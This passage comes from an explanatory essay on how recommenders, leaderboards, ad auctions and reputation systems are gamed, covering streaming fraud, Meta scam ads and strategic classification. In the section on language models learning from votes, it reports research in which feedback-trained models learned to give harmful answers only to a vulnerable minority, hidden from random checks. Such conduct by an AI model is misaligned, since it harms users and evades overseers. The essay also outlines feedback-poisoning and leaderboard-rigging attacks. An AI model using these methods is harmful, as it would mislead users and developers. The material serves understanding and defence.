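Smith's main difficulty was a shortage of songs. Spreading a billion plays across tens of thousands of tracks might avoid the attention that a billion plays of one track would have attracted. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". His software generated 80.9 million streams in a single month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

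A distributor warned Smith about the fraud twice in 2018, and a streaming service accused him of it in 2019, but he denied everything and continued until 2024. Music Business Worldwide reported that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some American streaming royalties to songwriters, played a key role in identifying the scheme.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On October 6, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). His was the first US conviction for streaming fraud. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted nearly four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists, which might be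 true of any one artist's monthly payment but can't be true of all artists' payments combined.

AI-made songs are now much easier to get. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), up from nearly 30,000 in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks. They account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, but the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

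Across the whole catalog, 8% of streams were fraudulent that year, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Together, these figures imply that AI-generated tracks received at most about a third of the fake streams Deezer detected. The 85% figure also partly reflects Deezer's policy of removing AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, which reduces their real streams and so raises the share that are fake.

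Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company also announced it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. Its figures also can't include fraud it fails to detect.

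### Language models that learn from votes

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can train the next version to produce more of the kind of answers users liked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on these ratings had probably contributed. This required no attack, because people tend to like answers that agree with them.

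Deliberate false feedback could do more specific damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access can change a model's behavior for everyone. A language model's answers vary randomly, so the attacker can get it to produce a false statement some of the time and vote for the answers that contain it. Training on those votes then makes the statement more likely in other people's conversations. In the paper's experiments, this method inserted invented facts and false financial news, and made a model write less secure code.

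In collaborative filtering, a fake profile mainly affects users with similar profiles. But a chatbot's users usually share one model, so a few votes on a subject that nobody else has rated could affect anyone who asks about it. Such a subject is much like a data void in a search engine.

One user's feedback can also affect the answers other users get without any retraining. Some programming assistants save answers that users have corrected or approved and show them to the model as examples for similar questions. *FDI* (2024) planted malicious examples in such a system through its ordinary feedback form. The system retrieved some of them for other users' questions, and the model could then copy the malicious code into its answers.

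Honest but unreliable feedback from a small minority can also teach a model to behave harmfully toward that minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers. After training, the model gave harmful answers to users who seemed to belong to that 2% and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. An operator who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see very few of the harmful answers. This happened without an adversary, purely because the objective was misspecified, whereas Hillel and colleagues' attacker exploited the same kind of objective on purpose.

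It's hard to say how much of this applies to the largest chatbots. Their developers don't publish how they filter or weight votes, and one person's votes may count for very little among millions.

### Voting leaderboards

Public votes also determine which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Hiding the names should stop people from voting for their favorite company.

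In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues could tell, more than 95% of the time, which model had written an answer. In their offline simulation of the site, an attacker who used this to vote consistently for or against one model could change the rankings with about a thousand votes. Rui Min and colleagues, also in 2025, found strategies that needed only hundreds of votes, again in simulation. Huang's team worked with the site's developers on defenses.

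So few votes can be enough because the leading models are often nearly tied. On the Elo scale used in chess, a five-point lead means a model should win about 50.7% of its comparisons with the next one. In a thousand direct comparisons, that is 507 wins to 493, and 15 false votes for the second model would reverse the order. The actual ranking also uses each model's results against all the others, which makes it somewhat harder to manipulate.

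A company can exploit a leaderboard without false votes by testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores best. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that several large developers had done this on Chatbot Arena. The best score is partly luck, as in regressional Goodhart.

### When users coordinate for a cause

Users sometimes coordinate their behavior to get what they think they deserve from an algorithm. Researchers call this *algorithmic collective action*. In the #DeclineNow campaign, for example, American delivery drivers agreed to refuse low-paying orders so that the app would offer more money.

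Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner studied how fans could help a little-known musician by placing a song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. De Toni and colleagues report that fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could get the recommender to suggest the artist significantly more often. Zhao and colleagues' attack used essentially the same method but a much larger share, 1%.

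De Toni and colleagues studied what a hostile group could do with a "Not Interested" button. They used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and a recently proposed type of recommender that limits how much unwanted content people see. The recommender estimates how likely each user is to reject each video and hides those whose estimated likelihood is above a cutoff. It uses past behavior to set the cutoff so that the average share of unwanted videos stays below a limit the operator chooses.

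When a group flags videos it doesn't really mind as unwanted, the software's estimate of how much unwanted content people see rises, and it hides more videos. Other users lose videos they would have enjoyed and get ones they have already watched instead. A group of 40 users, 1% of the total, reduced the quality of everyone else's recommendations by up to 20%, although they flagged no more than 1% of what they saw. They had so much influence because ordinary users hardly ever flag videos.

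The system still kept unwanted content below its limit, and the false reports made that easier. The group couldn't suppress a particular creator or subject, because the same cutoff applied to all videos. Setting a separate cutoff for each user greatly reduced the damage.

The fans and an attacker both choose their behavior for its effect on the training data, so their method doesn't distinguish them. Honesty seems a more promising distinction, because each fan is one real person who likes the musician, whereas hired clickers express opinions they don't hold and Smith pretended to be thousands of listeners. But gamers who bombard a game with bad reviews because they are angry at its publisher may be real customers with a sincere grievance, and their ratings can still mislead someone who only wants to know whether the game is good.

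It probably matters more who is harmed. The drivers wanted more money from the company that set their pay, though some customers may have waited longer for dinner. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the fans' strategy left recommendations of other songs largely intact. By contrast, if the same fans played an album on repeat all night with the sound off, they would still be real people who love the singer, but with a shared royalty pool, the singer's extra money would come from other musicians.

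## Ad auctions that deliver scams

Scammers who buy ads are the operator's customers, unlike spammers, who pay a search engine nothing for a high ranking, so the operator earns money from some of the people it is trying to keep out. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because Reuters obtained a large collection of its internal documents and began reporting on them in November 2025.

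The ad is usually the first step of a scam. In one case that Horwitz (2025) describes, ads on Facebook and Instagram led people into WhatsApp groups run from China, where organizers posing as American investment advisers steered them into buying a stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters. An ad system can easily record a click on the ad, but the theft happens later, in a chat or on another website.

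### How the auction works

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as all adults in France, and picks a goal, such as clicks, messages or purchases. Each time an eligible user is about to see an ad, the software compares the competing ads. Social Media Today summarizes Meta's explanation of the three things that count:

- The *bid* is what the advertiser is willing to pay for a result.
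- The *estimated action rate* is the predicted chance that this particular user will do what the advertiser wants.
- *Ad quality* depends on how many people hide or report the ad, and on warning signs such as sensational language.

Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes the formula as:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The ad with the highest total value wins. Suppose a bicycle shop bids $30 per sale, and the software predicts a 1% chance that a user will buy. A language course bids $10 per sign-up, with a predicted chance of 4%. If we ignore quality, the bicycle ad scores $0.30 and the course scores $0.40, so the course wins with a third of the bid. Meta says that ads with lower bids often win when a person is more likely to respond to them.

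The winner often pays less than it bid. In a simple version of the auction, it pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For the course, that is about $7.50, because $7.50 × 4% equals the bicycle shop's $0.30. Meta's *Bidding overview* puts the actual cost per result at around the bid or less, depending on the advertiser's settings.

### Why a scam can win

A shop that makes $30 on each bicycle can't afford to pay more than $30 for a sale. A fraudster who delivers nothing keeps almost everything the victim pays, so he can bid far more. He can also get a high action rate by promising whatever people most want. Horwitz's test ads asked about a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, far more than an honest investment fund can offer.

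The quality term should count against scams, but it depends partly on people recognizing them, because someone fooled by an ad has no reason to report it. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen et al., 2023) surveyed Facebook users about ads they had recently seen. The users disliked 49% of the deceptive ads and 29% of the ordinary ones. Their dislike is therefore some evidence that an ad is deceptive, but they did not object to about half of the deceptive ads.

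The responses come from real people, but they are a poor measure of value because a victim's reply to a scam looks the same as a customer's reply to a shop.

### How the software finds likely victims

The advertiser's goal also determines who sees the ad. If the goal is app installations, for example, Meta's software delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. It predicts this from what people do on Facebook and elsewhere. A business can add code called a *pixel* to its website to report purchases and other actions to Meta, and delivery improves as these reports accumulate. If the business is a scam, data on how victims respond can help the software find more victims.

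Suppose 1% of adults are susceptible to a fake investment, and 5% of them would respond to an ad for it, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. If 10,000 adults see the ad at random, about 100 of them are susceptible, and the ad gets about ten responses, five from each group. If the software instead shows the ad to 10,000 people of whom 20% are susceptible, it gets about 104 responses.

The ad software can find people susceptible to a scam by learning which patterns of behavior tend to precede a response. It doesn't need a category for lonely or indebted people, and the scammer doesn't need to know who is susceptible or why.

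Ali and colleagues found some independent evidence that ad delivery matters. Between November 2021 and September 2022, 132 American Facebook users each let a browser extension record their ads for three months. The researchers classified more than 32,000 of the ads by hand. They found that 36 of the participants received 80% of the views of deceptive ads, which were distributed much less evenly than views of ordinary ads. Older participants saw more deceptive ads and clickbait.

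Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook's delivery system played a significant role in this, because differences between demographic groups remained even when advertisers had not targeted older people or any other group. Such untargeted ads, which every adult in the United States was eligible to see, made up 22% of the problematic ads. The problematic category also included clickbait, products that Facebook may prohibit and sensitive subjects such as loans.

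That conclusion seems right, although the study can't show exactly what the system was responding to. It may have predicted that older people would click. Honest advertisers may also have bid less for older people, making them cheaper for other advertisers to reach. The panel was small, included only desktop users and predates Meta's current ad models.

According to the internal documents, Meta's personalization system is also likely to show more scam ads to users who click on them. The auction formula explains why. Suppose a scammer bids $30 for a user with a predicted action rate of 1%, which gives a score of $0.30, and loses to an honest ad that scores $0.40. If the user then clicks on a similar scam and the predicted rate rises to 1.5%, the scammer's score rises to $0.45, which is enough to win. This feedback loop can start with a click made out of curiosity or suspicion.

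Meta keeps improving its predictions. Meta (2026) reports that a new ad-ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, increased clicks by 5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 3% among the users it was aimed at. Better predictions help honest businesses and also any scammer whose ads get through Meta's checks.

The same optimization can undermine a ban in one country. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers' identities, Meta found in experiments that scam ads decreased there, but that its system showed the blocked ads more often in the other countries the advertisers had chosen. An internal document from March 2025 described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted" and said the harm would be too.

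### The test ads and Meta's suggestions

Horwitz needed very little expertise to run his own ads. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for a business called "Jeff Horwitz Research" and planned to spend about $300. He chose the countries and let Meta's system select the people in them who would see the ads. The ads started running within 20 minutes.

After four days they had received well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. If he spent the whole $300, each inquiry cost no more than about $8. One came from a man in North Carolina who had seen the ad while "up all night looking for work". It's impossible to know whether the software showed him the ad because he was looking for work, but a prediction model could learn from behavior such as job searches.

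Meta also offered to improve the ads with Advantage+, a feature that used AI to generate ten variants with new text and pictures of invented people of different ethnicities. One variant read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Other text advertised a steady weekly income from a "proven system" that did not exist. Meta suggested that Horwitz approve all the variants so that its software could test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims were false.

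This kind of testing finds the clearest or most attractive ad for an honest shop and the most effective lie for a scam. The operator's software can also write the lie, so it supplies some of the deception as well as the audience. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta would be able to produce and test 4,000 versions of an advertiser's material.

The experiment doesn't show how often Meta's checks fail in general, because Horwitz bought access through advertising agencies whose accounts had special protection. If Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it. Ordinary advertisers often lose a flagged ad immediately, as Horwitz confirmed in an earlier test. But he told the agencies that he didn't intend to follow Meta's rules, and none of them refused him, so a professional scammer could presumably buy the same protection.

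### How many scam ads there are

The Reuters stories contain several internal estimates, which measure different things:

| What Meta estimated | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods | 10.1%, or about $16 billion | Late 2024 |
| "Higher risk" scam ads shown per day | 15 billion | December 2024 |
| Yearly revenue from those higher-risk ads | $7 billion | Late 2024 |
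| Scam attempts per day that don't involve paid ads | 22 billion | December 2024 |
| Share of successful US scams that involved Meta's platforms | One third | May 2025 |

The 10.1% includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. "Higher risk" ads are a narrower group that showed clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion figure is the number of daily views of these higher risk ads, so an ad seen by a million people counts a million times. Dividing $7 billion by a year of these views gives about $1.28 per thousand views.

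Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in a combined $67 million a month. Meta estimated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China, or more than $3 billion in 2024, came from scams and other banned content.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but he declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes a further statement that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue.

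Meta is probably right that the estimate included some legitimate ads, but "less than 10%" could mean 9% or 2%. The company also took the 10.1% figure seriously enough to plan with it, and executives set targets of reducing the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Meta's classification could also miss fraud. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The others included job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. If the revenue estimate used the same rules, it would have left out many ads that the police considered fraudulent.

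The fall in user reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there are fewer scams or that people have stopped reporting them. Users had some reason to stop, since Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but users may not make that distinction when deciding whether to report an ad.

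Independent measurements are scarce. In Ali and colleagues' panel, 1.8% of the classified ads were deceptive and another 0.8% were for products that Facebook might prohibit. That is far below Meta's 10.1%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the panel figures are shares of ads in 2021 and 2022, whereas Meta's is an estimated share of revenue in 2024. The researchers also had to judge as outsiders whether an ad was deceptive, which is difficult because a competent scam can look like an ordinary shop.

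The most recent official figures are from December 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. It does not state the period these totals cover, so they neither confirm nor contradict the estimate of 15 billion views a day worldwide. The Commission singled out ads that used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to promote investments.

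Meta rejected the findings. Stone replied that the company had taken down over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and had caught 92% of them without a user report (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). That leaves about 13 million that Meta removed only after a report. The 92% covers only the ads Meta caught, so it doesn't measure how many scam ads Meta missed.

### Penalty bids

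Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. In 2024 the company began making suspected scammers below that threshold pay more to win, a measure it called a *penalty bid*.

In a simplified auction without the quality term, the winner pays the lowest bid that still wins. An honest advertiser bids $20 per action and competes against one scammer. Both ads have a predicted action rate of 2%, and the penalty halves the scammer's score.

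| Scammer's bid | Penalty | Scammer's score | Honest score | Winner | Price per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | $1.00 | $0.40 | Scammer | $20 |
| $50 | Score halved | $0.50 | $0.40 | Scammer | $40 |
| $30 | None | $0.60 | $0.40 | Scammer | $20 |
| $30 | Score halved | $0.30 | $0.40 | Honest advertiser | $15 |

The scammer who bids $50 still wins, but he must now bid at least $40 to match the honest advertiser's score, because $40 × 2% × ½ = $0.40. The scammer who bids $30 loses. The penalty therefore reduces the number of scam ads and increases the operator's income from each remaining one.

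The penalty can raise or lower Meta's total revenue. Suppose Meta holds one auction with each scammer, and each winning ad produces one action. Without the penalty, both scammers win and Meta earns $40. With it, Meta earns $55: $40 from the remaining scammer and $15 from the honest advertiser. But if there are ten scammers and nine of them bid $30, the penalty removes those nine scam ads and lowers Meta's revenue from $200 to $175.

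Meta's test results were closer to the second case. Stone said that in the months after the company introduced penalty bids, testing showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in overall ad revenue. This suggests that the penalties kept some scams out rather than simply earning Meta more from them. The size of either decline isn't public. Platformer was wary of treating fewer reports as success when Meta had failed to act on so many valid ones.

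There is a good argument for penalizing suspected scammers instead of banning them all. If the software estimates a 60% chance that each of 100 advertisers is a scammer, and its estimates are accurate, banning them all would shut out about 40 honest businesses. A penalty lets those businesses keep advertising, though at a higher price, and it can increase with the estimated chance of fraud.

But the scammers who can afford a penalty are the ones who make the most from each victim. In the example, the scammer who bids $50 survives the penalty because each response is worth more to him. A penalty may therefore remove a fake sunglasses shop and leave an investment fraud that takes people's savings.

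The penalty also changes who sees the remaining scam ads. The scammer who bids $30 loses the auction for a user with a predicted action rate of 2%. For a user with a predicted rate of 3%, the scammer's score is $30 × 3% × ½ = $0.45, which beats the honest advertiser's $0.40. The scammer's ads stop reaching the people who were less likely to respond but still reach those who were more likely to. In this model, views fall by more than responses.

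A large enough penalty would solve both problems. Cutting the score by more than 60% would exclude even the scammer who bids $50. But the operator would make the most money in that auction from a slightly smaller penalty. With a 59% cut, the scammer still wins, and his price rises to almost $49. Meta's real formula is not public, so outsiders can't tell how large its penalties are or whether revenue influenced them.

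Under one option in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, the company's software bids automatically for the advertiser and raises the effective bid as needed to get results. If a penalized advertiser could use that option, the software might raise the bid enough to overcome the penalty, although the advertiser's budget would then run out sooner.

Meta penalized even a known serious offender by charging it more for ads instead of dropping it. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology broke its rules against deceptive practices. The company was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, comparable to BMW and American Express. Meta told Reuters that it later ended the relationship, but didn't say when. The company's listed address was on a residential street in a mountain town, but Reuters went there and found that the address didn't exist. Uncertainty is a weak excuse for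 only penalizing an advertiser once the operator has found that most of its ads are deceptive, though it can justify a penalty for a new advertiser with a few odd signals.

### Google and TikTok

Other platforms also sell ads to scammers, but Platformer points out that none publishes the share of its ads that are scams. Comparisons therefore rely on indirect evidence.

In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded, without giving reasons, that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business reported that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks. These findings are credible because Meta had no obvious reason to flatter its competitors, but they describe how scammers and advertisers see the platforms, and the consultancy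 looked only at China.

The number of ads a company removes is a less useful measure. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, about three times as many as Meta reported removing in most of 2025. Platformer saw this as a sign that Meta was underperforming. That may be right, but Google also sells more advertising, and a company may remove more scams because it attracts more of them.

Consumer groups have tested how the platforms respond to reports. Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, and its members reported 893 ads in 13 countries that they considered fraudulent. Meta, TikTok and Google together removed 27% of the ads in response and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports (BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google*). Google removed 60% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 21%, while Meta rejected nearly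 43% of the reports it received (BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*).

Google removed the largest share of the ads reported to it, but its lead over TikTok may be smaller than it looks. TikTok said that another 37% of the ads reported to it were gone before it could review them. If so, 58% of those ads came down, which is close to Google's figure. The groups chose which ads to report, so the results don't measure how common scams are on each platform.

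Google responded that it blocks more than 99% of violating ads before they run, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. Like Meta's 92%, this figure can't include violations the company never identified. It would be better to compare platforms by taking random samples of the ads people see on each and checking them by hand, as Ali and colleagues did for Facebook.

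Scammers can also reach victims on a search engine without a prediction of who is vulnerable, because users have just typed in what they want. *ScamWorld* (2026) documents a sponsored Google listing for a television on wheels that led to a fake shop impersonating the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop used false stock counters to hurry buyers.

The buyer may now be an AI agent that browses and pays on a person's behalf. *ScamWorld* rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages and tested agents based on six leading language models. The scams deceived the agents 11% to 35% of the time, depending on the agent. The tests began at the scam website, so they don't show how often an agent would follow a scam ad.

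## Designing objectives that are harder to exploit

An operator can try to find and remove adversaries, or it can choose an objective that rewards them less. Removal has limits, because even without fake accounts, real people would still reply to insults and click on scams. Choosing an objective starts with the weights it gives to signals such as replies and clicks.

### A model of gaming

Milli and colleagues modeled the choice of weights with one user and two producers. Each producer offers one item, and one of the items is better. The platform ranks the two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors, such as clicks and likes. Each prediction has four parts:

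predicted behavior = value + bias + noise + effort

*Value* is what the item is worth to the user on reflection. *Bias* covers other reasons for the behavior, such as clicking out of curiosity. *Noise* is the prediction error that comes from limited data. *Effort* is what the producer adds by gaming the signal, for instance with a clickbait title, without improving the item.

Value-faithfulness and strategy-robustness then become numbers. The value-faithfulness of signal j, written VFⱼ, is the better item's expected lead on that signal when nobody games it. Strategy-robustness is Aⱼ in the cost of gaming:

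cost = ½ × (A₁e₁² + A₂e₂² + …)

Here eⱼ is the effort the producer puts into signal j. Because the effort is squared, doubling the amount of gaming quadruples its cost. Each producer tries to maximize its chance of ranking first minus this cost.

The model has one equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither producer can improve on alone. In it, both producers choose the effort

e = f(w·VF) A⁻¹w

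The vector w holds the weights, and A is the diagonal matrix of the costs A₁, A₂, and so on. For signal j, the formula gives an effort of f × wⱼ/Aⱼ, so producers put more effort into signals with large weights and less into those with high costs. The quantity w·VF is the better item's lead in total score, and f is the probability density of the noise at that lead. This density is larger when the lead is small, because a little extra score is then more likely to change the order.

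Both producers make the same effort, so their scores rise by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The best weights for the user are therefore the same as they would be if nobody gamed the system. Each signal's weight is its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its noise. Strategy-robustness affects only the producers, who would both be better off if neither had to waste the effort.

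The result is surprising because operators worry a lot about how easy a signal is to manipulate. It depends on both producers facing the same costs and being equally willing to game the ranking, but an honest publisher won't buy fake likes, however cheap they are.

### When only one side games

Suppose there are two signals, and the better item leads by 1 on the first and 2 on the second, so VF = (1, 2). The second signal is four times as hard to game, so A has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The noise in each prediction has a variance of 1.

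With equal weights of ½, the better item leads by ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. The difference between the two items' noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the better item comes first 93% of the time. In equilibrium, each producer puts about 0.065 units of effort into the first signal and 0.016 into the second. This raises both scores by 0.04 and changes nothing for the user.

Milli and colleagues do not analyze the case where only one producer games the signals. The figures for that case here come from an extension of their model, in which the better item's producer makes no effort and the other picks its best response. If the worse item's producer also pays only a tenth of the original costs, perhaps because it already owns fake accounts, it adds about 1.19 to its item's score and cuts the better item's lead from 1.5 to 0.31.

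| Weight on first and second signal | Better item first if nobody games, or both do equally | Better item first if only the worse producer games, at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 93% | 62% |
| 0 and 1 | 92% | 88% |
| ⅓ and ⅔ | 94% | 88% |

Putting all the weight on the signal that is harder to manipulate loses about one percentage point when there is no attack and avoids most of the damage when there is one. The weights in the last row, which are the best for the user according to the original model, do at least as well in both columns, so the operator doesn't have to drop the signal that is easier to manipulate.

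The low cost matters as much as the fact that only one side cheats. At the original costs, a single cheater would reduce the better item's chance only from 93.3% to 92.7%.

The example is also an easy case for the operator, because the signal that is harder to game happens to be more faithful. Star ratings, by contrast, may be faithful but easy to fake. Swapping the two leads, so that VF = (2, 1), makes the choice much harder.

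| Weight on the faithful, cheap signal and on the costly one | Nobody games, or both do equally | Only the worse producer games, at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ and ⅓ | 94% | 46% |
| ⅓ and ⅔ | 90% | 72% |
| 0 and 1 | 76% | 59% |

The weights in the first row are the best ones if nobody cheats, but with a single cheater they put the worse item first more than half the time. Moving to the second row loses four points when nobody cheats and gains 26 when someone does. Relying only on the costly signal makes results worse in both cases, because the ranking then ignores too much good information. I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers, which depend on invented costs.

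### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested part of their theory on data about roughly 70 million web links shared publicly on Facebook, including the number of reactions of each type to each link. To measure value, they assumed that a user who clicked "love" valued the link. They set the faithfulness of every other reaction to its correlation with "love".

They then estimated the best weights from one month of data from 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared these weights with Facebook's own, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes, and with weights based on faithfulness alone. Their weights, which also accounted for noise, favored "love" and "wow". Ranking with these weights produced the most user value of the three, along with less misinformation and links from better websites.

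The results on misinformation and website quality are more convincing because those measures come from fact-checkers and expert ratings that were not used to set the weights. The result on user value depends on the assumption about "love".

None of this tests resistance to gaming, because the researchers reranked old links and publishers had no chance to respond. If Facebook had announced that "love" reactions counted most, page operators would presumably have posted whatever attracted them, and AI-made pictures of sick children would probably have done well. The researchers acknowledge that producers' responses are hard to measure. They suggest monitoring the quality of the links that a set of weights favors, on the reasonable assumption that publishers will make more of whatever ranks well.

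### Strategic classification

The model belongs to a line of research on decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the field its name in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The Contestant then alters an applicant's features if acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original features.

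For example, a shopping site gives a "trusted seller" badge to anyone with 50 reviews, because sellers with at least 50 real reviews are usually good. Fake reviews cost $2 each and the badge is worth $60 to a seller, so a seller will buy up to 30 of them. Anyone with at least 20 real reviews can therefore get the badge.

The site can raise the threshold to 80 reviews. A seller with 50 real reviews will buy 30 fake ones to qualify, while a seller with 49 would need 31 and won't buy them. The badge again goes to exactly the right sellers, but only because every good seller with fewer than 80 real reviews buys fakes, and any who refuse lose the badge. The model with two producers likewise gives the right result when everyone games the system, but honest producers lose when only some do.

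The site could find its new threshold easily because the costs were simple. *Strategic Classification* proves that, for more general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the Jury already knows the right answer for every applicant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve, are hard to find. These are worst-case results, so an operator may still find a good rule for its own system, but it can't rely on a general method.

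The operator also has to know roughly how much it costs to game the system. If an adversary can open new accounts for almost nothing, requiring sellers to have more reviews or links mostly burdens honest sellers.

### Trust that starts from chosen seeds

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank in 2004 as a remedy for link farms. It lets PageRank's random surfer make random jumps only to a small set of *seed* pages that experts have checked. All other pages start with no score. Trust then spreads along links and weakens with distance from the seeds. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to spam.

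The formula for the link farm described earlier shows the effect. If λ is the score that flows in from outside links, and c is the chance that the surfer follows a link, the target page now scores

p₀ = cλ/(1 − c²)

The target's score no longer depends on the number of boosting pages, so a farm of a thousand pages does no better than a farm of one. If no outside pages link to the farm, the target scores zero.

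A spammer who gets an outside link can still multiply its effect by having the target and a boosting page link to each other. With c = 0.85, this loop raises the target's score from 0.85λ to 3.06λ, because the surfer keeps returning to the target and each visit adds to its score.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, closed this gap by scoring a page on the chance that the surfer reaches it before the next random jump. Repeat visits therefore add nothing, and a page's own links can't raise its score because the surfer follows them only after arriving. If the jumps also go only to seeds, creating extra pages doesn't help either. Removing a page's links to others can still lower their scores, but Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that a page can't overtake one at least twice as reputable by changing its own links.

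An attacker can get a link from a site that the seeds trust, or publish on one. The defense is still an improvement, because reputable sites such as newspapers are scarcer than web addresses. That scarcity also explains why buying links, renting space on respected sites and hacking university websites have all been profitable.

Similar methods look for fake accounts on social networks by spreading trust from known honest users through their friendships. They assume that fake accounts have few real friends and that honest users are well connected with each other. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users also have few connections, can defeat some of these methods.

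### Why every formula needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* reputation system can resist fake accounts by itself. A system is symmetric if its scores stay the same when the participants are relabeled, as Traupman explains in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*. PageRank is symmetric because it uses only the links between pages, while TrustRank isn't because it treats the seeds, which somebody has to choose, differently from other pages.

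In the proof, Ann ranks above Bob, and Bob copies the whole network. He creates a fake account for every account, including Ann's and his own, and reproduces all the links among the fakes. The network now has two identical halves, with the fake Ann in the same position as the real one. Swapping the labels of the two halves would change nothing, so a symmetric system must give both Anns the same score. Bob controls the fake Ann, so he now has an account that scores as high as the real Ann's. The only symmetric systems immune to this attack are useless ones that rank everybody equally.

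An attacker can't copy the whole web, but Loiseau's (2016) lecture slides, *Network Economics*, give a stronger version of the theorem in which adding just one account is still enough to improve someone's rank in some network. Hopcroft and Sheldon rightly point out that the theorem uses a very strict standard, under which fakes must never improve anyone's rank. An operator may be satisfied if they help only a little.

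Some asymmetric systems meet the strict standard. Loiseau lists one, PathRank, which judges an account by the length of the trust path to it from a chosen starting point. An attacker's fake accounts can only be reached through accounts that already trust the attacker or his fakes, so creating more of them doesn't shorten the path to him.

Even then, fakes can be useful in bulk. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system can stop any fake from scoring higher than its owner and still let a thousand fakes score nearly as high. The paper studies networks in which people exchange work and each fake can claim a share. The same weakness would matter in search, where a spammer with ten moderately trusted pages could fill a list of results.

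### Bridging between people who disagree

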